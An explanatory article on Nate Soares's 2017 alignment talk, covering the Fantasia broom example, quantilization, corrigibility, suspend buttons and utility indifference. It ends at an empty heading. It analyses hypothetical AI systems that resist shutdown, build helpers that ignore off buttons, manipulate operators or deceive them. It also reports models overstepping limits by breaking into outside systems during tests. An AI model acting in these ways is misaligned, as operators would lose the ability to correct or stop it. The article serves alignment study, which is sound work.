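# Nate Soares's 2017 talk "Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome"

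## What the talk argued and where it came from

In April 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the edited transcript of a talk that Nate Soares, then its executive director, had given at Google. *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* introduces AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend. Soares mainly argued that nobody yet knew how to direct a very capable system toward even a small goal without risking catastrophe. His main illustration was the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a workshop while filling a cauldron and which its owner cannot switch off.

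MIRI posted the transcript and a video on its blog on 12 April. Soares described the talk as recent but gave no date for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, reposted the text under Soares's name on 18 April. In its May newsletter, MIRI (2017) called the talk "probably the best general introduction" to its alignment work, and its year-end appeal for donations, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), directed new readers to it.

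### Soares and Yudkowsky

Soares had been a software engineer at Google. He told the science magazine Nautilus that around 2012 he came across arguments that AI able to do original science could do enormous good if people aligned it well. He was surprised that the arguments were solid and that so few researchers were working on alignment. He wrote to MIRI in mid-2013, joined as a researcher about six months later, and succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as director on 1 June 2015. In early 2017 he sat on a technical safety panel with people from DeepMind and OpenAI at the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar conference, according to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter*.

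Much of the talk's material came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky lectured at Stanford in May 2016 and gave a shorter version at New York University that October, titled "Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI". MIRI published an abridged transcript of the Stanford lecture, *AI Alignment*, in December. Soares's slides at Google have the New York title and the line "Adapted from a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky". The Stanford lecture includes the cauldron, the formulas, the suspend button and a section on lessons from NASA and cryptography. Soares left out Yudkowsky's discussion of programs that rewrite their own code. He also left out the opening argument for describing advanced agents in terms of utility at all, which a newcomer needs in order to follow the rest.

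### Objectives and expected utility

An objective function, or utility function, gives each outcome a score. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it needs a way to score actions with uncertain outcomes. The usual way is expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' scores, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action.

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

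The agent then picks an action for which this number is high. Soares wrote this step as "sorta-argmax" because a real program doesn't have time to check every action and has to settle for a good one.

In the lecture that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argued that a future machine would choose in this way because an agent that does not will throw away resources. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads, so every probability is halved. Suppose someone scores nothing at 0, $1 million at 10 and $5 million at 11. The first pair then comes to 10 against 9.9 and the second to 5 against 4.95, so the safer gamble scores higher both times. No choice of scores can produce both of the popular preferences, because halving two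 numbers never changes which is larger. Someone with those preferences will pay a penny to switch gambles before the coin lands and another penny to switch back after it comes up heads.

This argument shows that an agent which avoids all such losses behaves as if it had a utility function. It does not show that any particular program will be that consistent, or what its utility function would contain. Soares skipped the argument and began with a program written to maximize a score, which shortened the talk but left a large assumption unstated.

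### Misspecified objectives instead of rebellion

Soares began by rejecting an idea he thought journalists had spread, in which a machine becomes intelligent, develops a human hunger for power, and decides its programmed goals are foolish. He called this confused. He argued that the processor executes one instruction after another, and that even a program that rewrites its own objectives does so because its original code led it to. He also argued that we shouldn't expect a machine that outdoes people at science to resemble a person, any more than early airplanes resembled birds.

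Soares presented a concern from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, instead of the idea that AI might rebel. In the passage reproduced in MIRI's transcript, Russell says the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality ...". A high-quality decision here is one with a high expected score on an objective that a person wrote down, and that person may have left things out. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables, and the objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values.

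For example, a program might divide a machine's ten daily hours between production, *x*, and maintenance, *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 10, with an objective that counts only production. The best plan by that objective is *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, because every hour of maintenance is an hour taken from production. The example also shows why Russell wrote "often". If maintenance had not competed with production for anything, maximizing production would not have required changing it. So the argument is strongest when a system is powerful enough to affect many things people care about, and those things draw on the same time, money or matter as its task.

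Soares drew the problem as a pipeline. People have an intended value function, *V*, and the system ends up with some objective, *U*. Alignment means getting *U* to match *V*. He thought reporters asked mostly about the two ends of the pipeline (whether the wrong people would build the machine first, and whether it would acquire desires of its own), and he wanted attention on the middle. His example was a hypothetical box that takes any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the output extremely large. In the April 2017 repost, Soares wrote that he would know how to cause "a random catastrophe" with such a box but not how to do good with it. The version now on MIRI's site has the narrower claim that he could not use the box to develop a new technology or advance a scientific frontier without causing catastrophes. Both versions imply that it makes little difference who holds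 the box.

That ranking of worries depends on the failure being nearly total. A system that follows its operators imperfectly, but well enough to be useful, is also useful to operators with bad aims, so who controls it matters a good deal even before anyone has solved alignment.

### The four propositions

Russell's point explains how a mistake gets made. Soares offered four propositions to explain why the mistake would be grave and why it was worth working on in 2017. He had made an earlier four-part case in *Four background claims* (2015), an essay for MIRI.

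The first claim is that goals and capabilities are independent, or "orthogonal". Knowing what a system optimizes does not reveal how well it optimizes, or vice versa. Some people expect a cauldron-filling machine to drop the job as beneath it once it is clever enough. Soares replied that a programmer could build such a machine, but could equally build one that never stops looking for better ways to fill cauldrons.

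Second, most goals favor the same instrumental strategies, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, because these help with almost anything. Soares borrowed Russell's example of a robot that fetches milk from the supermarket. Suppose the robot estimates a 99% chance of surviving one route, a 90% chance of surviving another, and a 95% chance of finding milk if it arrives intact. Its chance of success is about 94% by the first route and 86% by the second. It takes the first because it cannot fetch milk if it is destroyed, even though its objective contains no term for survival and it has no fear of death.

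The third proposition is that general-purpose AI may gain capability quickly and by a large margin. Human brains are nowhere near the limits of what hardware can do. Progress can jump when a large company buys a promising startup and multiplies its computing power, when a system first gets access to the internet, when someone finds a better algorithm, or when the system begins to improve its own design. Soares added in a note that human science is slow partly because training a scientist takes decades and people can convey only limited information by talking. Minds that could learn a field in ten minutes and copy ideas directly to one another would not have those delays. Soares does not estimate in the talk how likely or how fast any of these jumps would be.

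He wasn't exact about dates either. He thought it likely that people would build "something like an automated scientist in our lifetimes". *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a 2016 appeal, had been less definite, putting smarter-than-human AI 15 to 150 years away. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The fourth proposition, that alignment is hard, matters most to the argument. The first proposition implies that a capable system will not share human goals merely because it is capable, and the second that a system with different goals is likely to compete with people for resources. The third implies that the system could win, and the fourth that preventing all this takes a great deal of work. The conclusion depends on all four. If capability grew slowly, for instance, people could find and fix a bad objective while the system was still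 weak, and if alignment were easy, ordinary engineering would solve it without special effort. Soares concluded only that the problem deserved priority, and he said explicitly that the propositions did not imply doom.

Two of the links in the argument are weaker than they sound in the summary. For the first, Soares claimed on his slides only that people can "in theory" build an AI system to pursue almost any objective. This means intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it leaves open which goals the systems that companies actually train will have, and a training method might tie capability and good behavior together quite closely. The second link depends on further conditions. A robot that takes the safer road to the shop doesn't conflict with anyone. Its caution leads to conflict only if people want to stop it or need what it is using, and if its options include acting against them.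 Soares was also more careful about the third proposition on his slides, where he listed "potential ways" for AI to gain power, than in the transcript, where he described large and rapid gains as likely.

### Why alignment should be hard

Soares said his chief reason for the fourth proposition was that he had worked on these problems and found them difficult, and he invited the audience to try some. He also tested whether a field understands its problem by asking whether it could solve the problem with an arbitrarily large computer. Chess passes this test, because a program could build the whole tree of possible games and work backwards from the end to see whether white can force a win. In a note to MIRI's transcript, he argued that nobody could have given that answer before Claude Shannon's paper on computer chess, and that alignment was still in that state. With unlimited computing power,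 he said, he could write a program that powerfully reshaped the future in no particular direction, but not one that safely put a strawberry on a plate. This is decent evidence that a theory was missing, but weaker evidence that alignment would be hard in practice, because engineers often get things to work before they have the theory. Soares himself noted that programs learned to recognize cats after every attempt to define a cat by hand had failed.

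Beyond experience, he gave three structural reasons, each a comparison with another branch of engineering.

Rockets and airplanes obey the same physics, but a far larger share of rockets explode. A rocket passes through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, does so faster, and carries more explosive material, so a small flaw is more likely to destroy it. Likewise, the fact that "it's all just AI" doesn't guarantee that safety work on today's narrow systems will carry over to general AI. The analogy doesn't show that general AI differs from narrow AI as rockets differ from airplanes, and for that claim Soares offered a mechanism but no data. Once a system models how its operators' decisions affect its success and how its own behavior affects what they believe, a small error in its objective can lead to deception, which a simpler program cannot produce.

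Rocket engineers can watch a rocket blow up and build another. Soares's second comparison, between a space probe and a phone app, is about losing that chance. He said that NASA has had three teams independently write the same software and has flown all three versions, using a majority vote when their outputs differ. NASA is this cautious because engineers can correct a distant probe only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs corrections all still work. This reasoning is sound, and it applies to any system that people repair through the system itself. But a probe is out of reach because it is far away, whereas an AI system runs on computers in a building. The AI system is out of reach only if it has copied itself elsewhere or acts to keep people from changing it, so the comparison assumes the second proposition and cannot separately support it. The comparison also assumes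 that the first deployment differs sharply from all the tests before it. If developers release a long series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, they get more chances to learn than NASA gets with a probe.

Soares compared alignment to computer security more tentatively, describing it on his slide as only "sort of like" security. A dozen flaws in a program may not be serious in normal use, but they become serious when an attacker finds them all and chains them together. Alignment is similar in that an optimizer, like an attacker, searches a huge number of possibilities, and the highest-scoring ones are often strange cases that the designer never imagined. For Soares, the aim is to build a system that never becomes hostile, and he called trying to outwit a hostile AI a losing game.

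Soares supported this comparison with a real case. The researchers Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillating circuit. The algorithm ignored the capacitor on the chip and, in Soares's telling, turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that replayed a signal from the testing equipment. The trick might never have appeared in a simulation. The case shows that even a weak search can find solutions outside those its designers had in mind, and it is reasonable to extrapolate that a stronger search will stray further. Concluding that the result will be dangerous takes another step, since the radio harmed no one and the danger depends on what the system can reach and what its objective omits.

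Soares combined the comparisons in his advice to treat alignment "like a secure rocket probe" and to start writing the ideas down formally so that other people could find the mistakes.

### First reactions

Soares also posted the transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and argument to do good. One reader said it was probably the best introduction to AI safety they had seen, and another praised its use of a familiar film.

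The most substantial objection there concerned consciousness, which Soares had set aside as a confusion of the press. The reader asked whether a future in which AI systems gradually replace people is obviously a nightmare if those systems have experiences that matter morally. A world full of unaligned machines might be wonderful if they were conscious, the reader argued, but would be dead if they were not. Someone who wrote as "we" for MIRI and referred to Soares in the third person replied that consciousness is important but is a separate question from intelligence, and that there is a reason to take alignment first. People care about the suffering and happiness of minds in general, the respondent said, so a machine that really shared human values would look after conscious machines too. Solving consciousness would not help with alignment, because a conscious being can still do terrible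 things.

The reader granted that last point but still objected that trying to build one dominant, perfectly aligned system carries grave risks, and that whether to take them depends on how bad the alternative is. The respondent denied that MIRI favored such an attempt, saying it would prefer the most limited system able to end the period of danger. The respondent added that trusting conscious machines to make a good world is a gamble, since they might suffer as easily as flourish. MIRI's side has the stronger argument on the engineering question, because how to get a system to pursue a given goal does not depend on whether the system feels anything. The objection still holds on the question of how much is lost if the effort fails, since that may well depend on whether the machines are conscious.

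The talk's imagery reached a wider public in March 2018, when Nautilus published an email interview with Soares by its blog editor, Brian Gallagher. Soares again recommended *Fantasia* over the *Terminator* films, because Mickey Mouse succeeds in aiming the broom and things still go badly for him. He said his question was how anyone could safely use algorithms that automate science, and he distinguished this from "AI ethics", in which he included trolley problems for self-driving cars and legal rights for machines. He also said he largely expected "surface-level methods", which reward a system for good behavior and punish it for bad, to fail.

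In the same interview, Soares predicted that a self-driving car or a Go program would not one day "wake up" as a general intelligence. He said that general reasoning poses design problems that narrow systems would not solve by accident, so anyone who wanted a general reasoner would have to build one from the start. He added that such predictions are notoriously hard and that he remained quite uncertain. The general-purpose systems that followed grew out of programs trained to predict the next word of a text. That looks rather like a narrow task turning into a general ability, although one could argue that predicting all of human writing is not a narrow task.

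## Why filling a cauldron goes wrong, and the case for limited tasks

In Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. He splits it with an axe, and then both halves fetch water. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice and chops his broom to splinters, which become a crowd of brooms carrying water.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how programs learn from rewards, uses the story to illustrate a reward that leaves out cases its designer never thought of. Soares made the same point, but he also drew the less familiar lesson that a goal with a clear finishing point can become open-ended when a machine maximizes its chance of success.

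### The broom as a program

In the transcript that MIRI published, Mickey gives the broom this objective:

$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

The broom's program searches the available actions for one with a high expected score:

$$\underset{a \in A}{\text{sorta-argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{broom}} \mid a]$$

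Because a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one 0, the expected score of an action is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. This works well at first, since each bucket raises that probability and Mickey wants the water. The trouble starts when the cauldron is almost certainly full and the broom still has time and buckets left.

One fault is that the objective leaves out nearly everything else Mickey cares about. Soares sketched a fuller version:

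$$U_{\text{human}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \\ -10 & \text{if the workshop floods} \\ +0.2 & \text{if it's funny} \\ -1{,}000{,}000 & \text{if someone dies} \\ \ldots & \text{and a great deal more} \end{cases}$$

In the Stanford lecture, Yudkowsky pointed out that these omissions would hardly matter if the broom could only leave the cauldron full or empty, because both scoring rules rank full above empty. They matter once the broom has other options, such as pouring more water into a full cauldron.

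The other fault is that the broom maximizes an expected score and can never be completely sure of success. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. A broom that is 99.9% sure and has resources left over will use them to become a little surer. Mickey's objective looks task-like, meaning that the broom could finish the job without using ever more resources, since the score includes no points per bucket and can never exceed 1. But Soares called such a goal open-ended, because further effort always raises the expected score slightly.

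An example with invented numbers shows how the two faults combine. Suppose the cauldron is full with probability 0.999, and one more bucket would raise that by 0.0005 but flood the room with probability 0.01. By the broom's objective, stopping scores 0.999 and pouring 0.9995, so it pours. If the objective also subtracted 10 points for a flood, pouring would score 0.9995 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.8995, so the broom would stop. Any penalty above 0.05 would be enough to stop this bucket, so Mickey wouldn't need to judge accurately how bad a flood is.

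Even with floods on the list, the broom will keep taking any step that raises its chance of success and carries no listed penalty, such as posting a second broom to guard the cauldron. A longer list also gives the broom more outcomes to guard against. If a death subtracts a million points, a one-in-a-billion chance of one lowers the expected score by 0.001, as much as all the remaining doubt about the cauldron. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Some chance of harm always remains, so the robot would never be finished.

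If the list were complete, and included Mickey's dislike of fussing and waste, maximizing it would do him no harm. So endless effort is dangerous only because the objective is incomplete. Soares claims that maximizing makes even a small omission harmful, because the system keeps acting long after the useful work is done.

He added that a safe overall goal may not be enough. A large system might have a task-like goal but contain a part that maximizes memory efficiency, and that part could behave like the broom without the designers noticing.

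### Starting with limited tasks

Soares proposed starting with goals of limited scope and putting off any attempt to "solve" the whole of morality. His informal version of such a goal was to fill the cauldron without being too clever about it, working too hard, or causing harms he hadn't anticipated. The terms "task-like" and "open-ended" are his, and he listed "limited task-based AI" among the open problems. "Task-directed AGI" is Yudkowsky's term for a general AI system built to carry out limited tasks set by its operators.

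Soares's example of a very simple limited task was putting a strawberry on a plate. His example of a very simple open-ended goal was maximizing the amount of diamond in the universe. He didn't know how to make a system do either, even with unlimited computing power. The strawberry task is hard mostly because side effects must be ruled out. The diamond goal has no such condition, so it mainly tests whether anyone can direct a system at a definite physical thing at all.

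In 2023 Soares restated the advice as "first aim for a minimal pivotal task". A pivotal task is one large enough to end the period in which somebody's AI might cause a catastrophe. A system able to do this would need wide powers, because the task is much larger than the one in the strawberry example, and the limits on its effort would have to hold while it used those powers. Limiting the task therefore removes less of the danger than the strawberry example suggests.

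Soares named three research problems whose solutions would express his informal instruction mathematically. Mild optimization means getting a system not to try too hard, conservatism means keeping it away from absurd strategies, and impact measures are ways to penalize large unanticipated consequences.

Yudkowsky had explained in his lecture why impact is hard to measure. One could subtract a penalty from the broom's score for every object its action disturbs. That works until the system learns about gravity and concludes that moving anything disturbs everything, after which every action gets the same penalty. Or one could compare the world after an action *a* with the world after doing nothing, ∅, and add up the differences over all the variables *x* in the system's model:

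$$\text{Impact}(a) = \sum_i \lVert x_i^{a} - x_i^{\varnothing} \rVert$$

A system with this penalty might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway to keep the death statistics unchanged. It might reason that any action will eventually change the weather, so it has no reason to limit its effects on the atmosphere. Or it might trick people into thinking it had done nothing. These examples show that two simple formulas fail, but they leave open whether a better one exists.

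### From "good enough" to quantilization

The natural first attempt at mild optimization is to let the broom accept any plan that is good enough, say one with at least a 0.95 chance of filling the cauldron. This rule sets no maximum, so it accepts a plan that floods the workshop for a 0.9995 chance as well as a sensible plan with a 0.96 chance, and it gives no reason to prefer the sensible one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises the further problem that a system that accepts any good enough plan might build a maximizer, because doing so is a very effective way to pass the threshold.

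That article summarizes work by Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, who proposed an alternative called quantilization. It starts from a base distribution, γ, which could be the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The system ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from that group at random, in proportion to the original weights. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among people:

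$$P_q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

For example, suppose that one in a thousand of the plans people might use to fill a cauldron would flood the workshop, doing 10 units of harm. Suppose also that the objective is so badly written that it ranks all the flooding plans at the top.

| How the system chooses | Chance of a flood | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies people at random | 0.001 | 0.01 |
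| Picks from the top 10% | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Picks from the top 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

Taylor proved that a system picking from the top 10% does at most ten times the expected harm of one that copies people, however bad the objective. The same limit applies to the chance of building a maximizer. If a person would build one once in a million tries, the system would do so at most once in a hundred thousand.

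The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens when the system makes many choices in a row. If the broom picks each of three steps separately from the top 10%, a disastrous sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was among people. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do poorly where ordinary actions already tend to have extreme results. A quantilizer will almost never find a plan that no person would think of, because such a plan has almost no weight in γ. This is meant to prevent plans that cause a flood, but it is a serious drawback when the task needs new science.

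Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple games, using people's recorded play as the base distribution. In each game he gave the program a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged hopper got points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. Programs trained to maximize the flawed score leaned forward and fell over, and they exploited the flaws in the other two games as well. Quantilizers avoided these failures and did better than the maximizers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopper game, where the best one picked from the top 1%, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory guaranteed anything.

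Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a related approach, training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the comments on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of this approach called training a quantilizer an open problem. A rough substitute is to draw ten plans from a model of human behavior and carry out the one that scores best. This keeps the tenfold limit, because the system can choose a bad plan only if it is among the ten drawn.

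A reader there argued that diminishing returns were also needed to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make "really really really sure" it had finished. The broom has the same problem, but diminishing returns alone would not solve it, because the broom already gains nothing from a second full cauldron. It overdoes the task because extra effort doesn't lower its score. It would stop only if the score fell with the resources it used up or the disturbance it caused.

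### Whether trained systems are maximizers

The discussion so far concerns a program written to maximize a score. Today's AI systems are mostly large language models, which companies first train to predict text and then train further with rewards. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argued that these models are not maximizers, because they choose each step of a plan for its plausibility in context, and what counts as plausible depends on the values in the human writing they learned from. On his account, a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as raw material. He also argued that no computer could maximize a realistic objective, since even listing everything that might obstruct a paperclip factory would take forever. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues more modestly that real agents are rarely optimal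 and that current ones violate the consistency conditions of standard decision theory.

The argument about computing only slightly weakens Soares's case. He put "sorta" in front of "argmax" for this reason, and the broom in the example only had to compare two actions. Chess programs also win without examining every possible game.

A better objection is that such plans are implausible. A model that imitates human writing draws its plans from something like Taylor's base distribution, and people seldom flood a workshop to be 0.05% surer of a full cauldron. But when a company then rewards the model for finishing tasks, high-scoring actions become more likely, much as they do when a quantilizer picks from a smaller top fraction. Unlike quantilizing, this training doesn't guarantee a limit on how common a rare action can become. Heylighen himself expects that the harder anyone pushes a system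 to maximize one value, the more it will exploit loopholes. He and Soares therefore disagree partly about how hard developers will push.

Training might also produce a maximizer that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model itself searches for good answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this could happen because a model that has to do well in many different situations may do better by planning than by memorizing a response to each one. The model may plan toward a different objective from the one its developers trained it on, since the two only have to agree on the training data.

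If this reply is right, the danger remains but the prediction is less specific, because nobody can be confident that an objective nobody wrote has the broom's particular flaw. A model might just as well learn to dislike waste, or to stop when a person would. Yudkowsky's argument that advanced agents will act as if they had a utility function doesn't rule out these possibilities, because an agent that puts a high value on stopping early can be consistent.

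### Evidence from language models

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models pursue a limited goal past its limit. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four tasks in text-only simulations. The first task was to hold a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, and the second was to hold two quantities at once. The third was to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. The fourth was to divide a limited harvest between two goods, with each additional unit of a good worth less than the one before. Each model did ten trials of 100 steps on each task and saw its reward after every step.

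Both models largely succeeded with one target, but with two they often did well for a while and then drove one quantity far past its target. In one trial, a quantity was already about 300 above target at step 31, yet GPT-4o mini added 15 units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity was 10,984 above target. In one trial of the harvest task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing ten units fairly evenly between two goods, but by step 11 it was giving all ten to one, and it ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint to balance the two goods helped but did not prevent every failure. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published example trials but no failure rates, so it is unclear how common these runaways were.

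They saw a resemblance to runaway maximizers, but the mechanism looks different from the broom's, which pours because pouring raises its score. These models kept adding to a quantity even though this lowered the reward they were shown. A competent maximizer of that reward would have stayed near the target. They suggest, as one explanation, that a model copies the pattern of its recent actions, which fits very well with a series that goes 15, 20, 25 and continues to 325. In a write-up, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that the models neglected the second target only sometimes, whereas the paper had described the neglect as general. For example, GPT-4o mini kept the other quantity close to its target in the trial that reached 10,984.

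Agents built from language models behave more like the broom. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a common failure is that an agent keeps searching a topic after it has found the key information. When several agents share a job, one assigned to check answers may reject results that already meet the goal, because it accepts only answers beyond doubt. This resembles Soares's warning about parts of a system with objectives of their own. So far the result is mostly wasted computing, and an agent that fails to notice it has enough information would also behave this way.

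*AgentAbstain* (2026) covers a related weakness, acting when one shouldn't. It tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the right response was to act in one version and to hold back in the other. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. A model can fail to hold back because it overlooks a reason to stop, though, without weighing any gain from carrying on.

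*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Anthropic's models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly when they broke into real outside systems during tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with OpenAI's previous model. The incidents are evidence that a capable system working on a bounded task can override limits its operators assumed would hold, and OpenAI's result suggests that developers can reduce such behavior. But breaking rules to finish a task is different from being unable to stop after finishing it. To test for the broom's mechanism, an experimenter would have to let a system succeed, leave it with spare resources and a little doubt about its success, and see whether it used more resources when either the supply or the doubt increased.

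## The shutdown problem and utility indifference

A system good enough at modeling its surroundings will predict a lower score if someone stops it, so it will favor actions that keep it running, as Russell's milk-fetching robot does. In the transcript MIRI published, Soares called Mickey's failure with the axe realistic for any such system. This is a problem for the common reply to the broom example, that people can always pull the plug.

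The strength of this incentive depends on how much work is left. A broom that stops before its first bucket loses almost a whole point of utility. One that stops after the cauldron is full may lose only 0.0005 points, and would not risk more than that to stay on.

Soares claimed that designers have to build a capable system so that it never looks for ways around shutdown, though he did not claim that shutting one down is impossible. He also said that nobody should run code that would resist shutdown, even if they are sure the resistance would fail. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) compared relying on that failure to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

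### Putting the button in the objective

Soares's first repair adds a suspend button, *B*, to the broom's objective:

$$U'_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full and } B = \text{OFF} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty and } B = \text{OFF} \\ 1 & \text{if the robot is suspended and } B = \text{ON} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Suspended" is hard to define. A robot might meet the definition while a helper it had built went on filling the cauldron. Even with a perfect definition, the robot has a reason to get the button pressed. If suspending itself is certain to work, it scores 1 with the button on. With the button off, it can expect only 0.999, because it is never quite sure the cauldron is full.

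Lowering the reward for suspension to 0.5 gives the robot a reason to prevent a press, since a press would then leave the robot 0.499 worse off. Only a reward of exactly 0.999 makes it indifferent, and that figure changes as the work goes well or badly. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that an agent will accept a loss to prevent a press if the reward for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if the reward is too high. They warned that an agent unable to reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people would press it.

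*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends building systems whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system would press its own off button if it had access to it, so one that worked out how to escape human control would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone. Goldstein argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious. The design makes sense as a tripwire, but anyone who wants work from such a system has to keep the button out of its reach, and that is when the system would benefit from manipulating people.

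Soares wanted a way to combine a normal objective with a suspend objective that would meet three conditions:

- Operators can switch between the two objectives.
- The system has no incentive to control which one is active.
- If its normal work might damage the operators' ability to switch, it has an incentive to prevent that.

He knew of no method that met all three conditions. They are a small part of corrigibility, the 2015 paper's name for a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to keep the means of correction working. Under the paper's definition, a corrigible system also doesn't deceive its programmers, and it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them.

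### Making the system indifferent

Utility indifference means adjusting the scores so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its off button. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. An ordinary AI would try to get control of the guard or the explosives, and an indifferent one would have no reason to. In the talk, Soares got this effect by adding a correction, θ:

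$$U_{\text{switch}} = \begin{cases} U_{\text{normal}} & \text{if the button is OFF} \\ U_{\text{suspend}} + \theta & \text{if the button is ON} \end{cases}$$

$$\theta = \max_{act} \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid act] - \max_{act} \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid act]$$

For the broom, θ = 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. Suspension then scores 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, exactly what the broom expects from carrying on. The broom therefore gains nothing by pressing the button or by guarding it, and would not give up any water to do either.

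This meets the second condition in the simple case but fails the third. Suppose the broom needs a helper and can build either one that obeys the button and fills the cauldron with probability 0.999, or one that ignores the button and succeeds with probability 0.9995, perhaps because it doesn't spend time checking for a signal. The helper that ignores the button is slightly better if nobody presses it and much worse if somebody does. But the correction is meant to make a press worth exactly as much as no press, so the broom expects 0.9995 from this helper either way and 0.999 from the obedient one, and it builds the one that ignores the button. Soares said the formula amounts to setting the probability of a press to zero, so the system would let someone delete the button's code as dead code.

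The 2015 paper shows more exactly how this happens. There the agent takes an action *a*₁, observes *o*, which reveals whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action *a*₂. *U*ₙ is the normal objective and *U*ₛ the shutdown objective:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if } o \notin \text{Press} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if } o \in \text{Press} \end{cases}$$

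$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid O \notin \text{Press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid O \in \text{Press};\, a_1]$$

The term *f* serves the same purpose as θ, but its value depends on the action already taken. Once someone has pressed the button, *f* is fixed and can't affect the final choice, so the agent shuts itself down. The problem is its effect on the earlier choice. Suppose the shutdown objective gives 1 if everything stops and 0 if a helper keeps running. For the obedient helper, *f* is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. For the ignoring helper, it is 0.9995 − 0 = 0.9995, which fully compensates the agent for failing to shut everything down. A million-point penalty for a runaway helper wouldn't help, because *f* would rise by a million to offset it.

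The talk combines the two steps and makes θ a single number, calculated from the best available acts. This changes the result more than Soares suggested. With both helpers available, θ is 0.9995 − 1 = −0.0005. After a press, the obedient helper scores 0.9995 and the ignoring one −0.0005, because a fixed θ doesn't compensate for the runaway helper. The broom would therefore choose the obedient design whenever it thought the chance of a press was above about 0.05%. Soares's remark about zero probability holds for the 2015 formula, but it holds for the talk's formula only if the suspend objective ignores what helpers do. The fixed θ also brings back a small reason for the broom to want the button pressed, because once it has built the obedient helper, it scores 0.9995 after a press and 0.999 without one.

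Soares and colleagues illustrated the failure with an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop on command. Requiring it to preserve its ability to shut down above all else would not work either, because it might then spend enormous resources checking and rechecking that ability, much as the broom kept fetching water. The right shutdown behavior is also unclear on a building site, where machines that halt at once might endanger people nearby.

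### Inflated expectations and managed news

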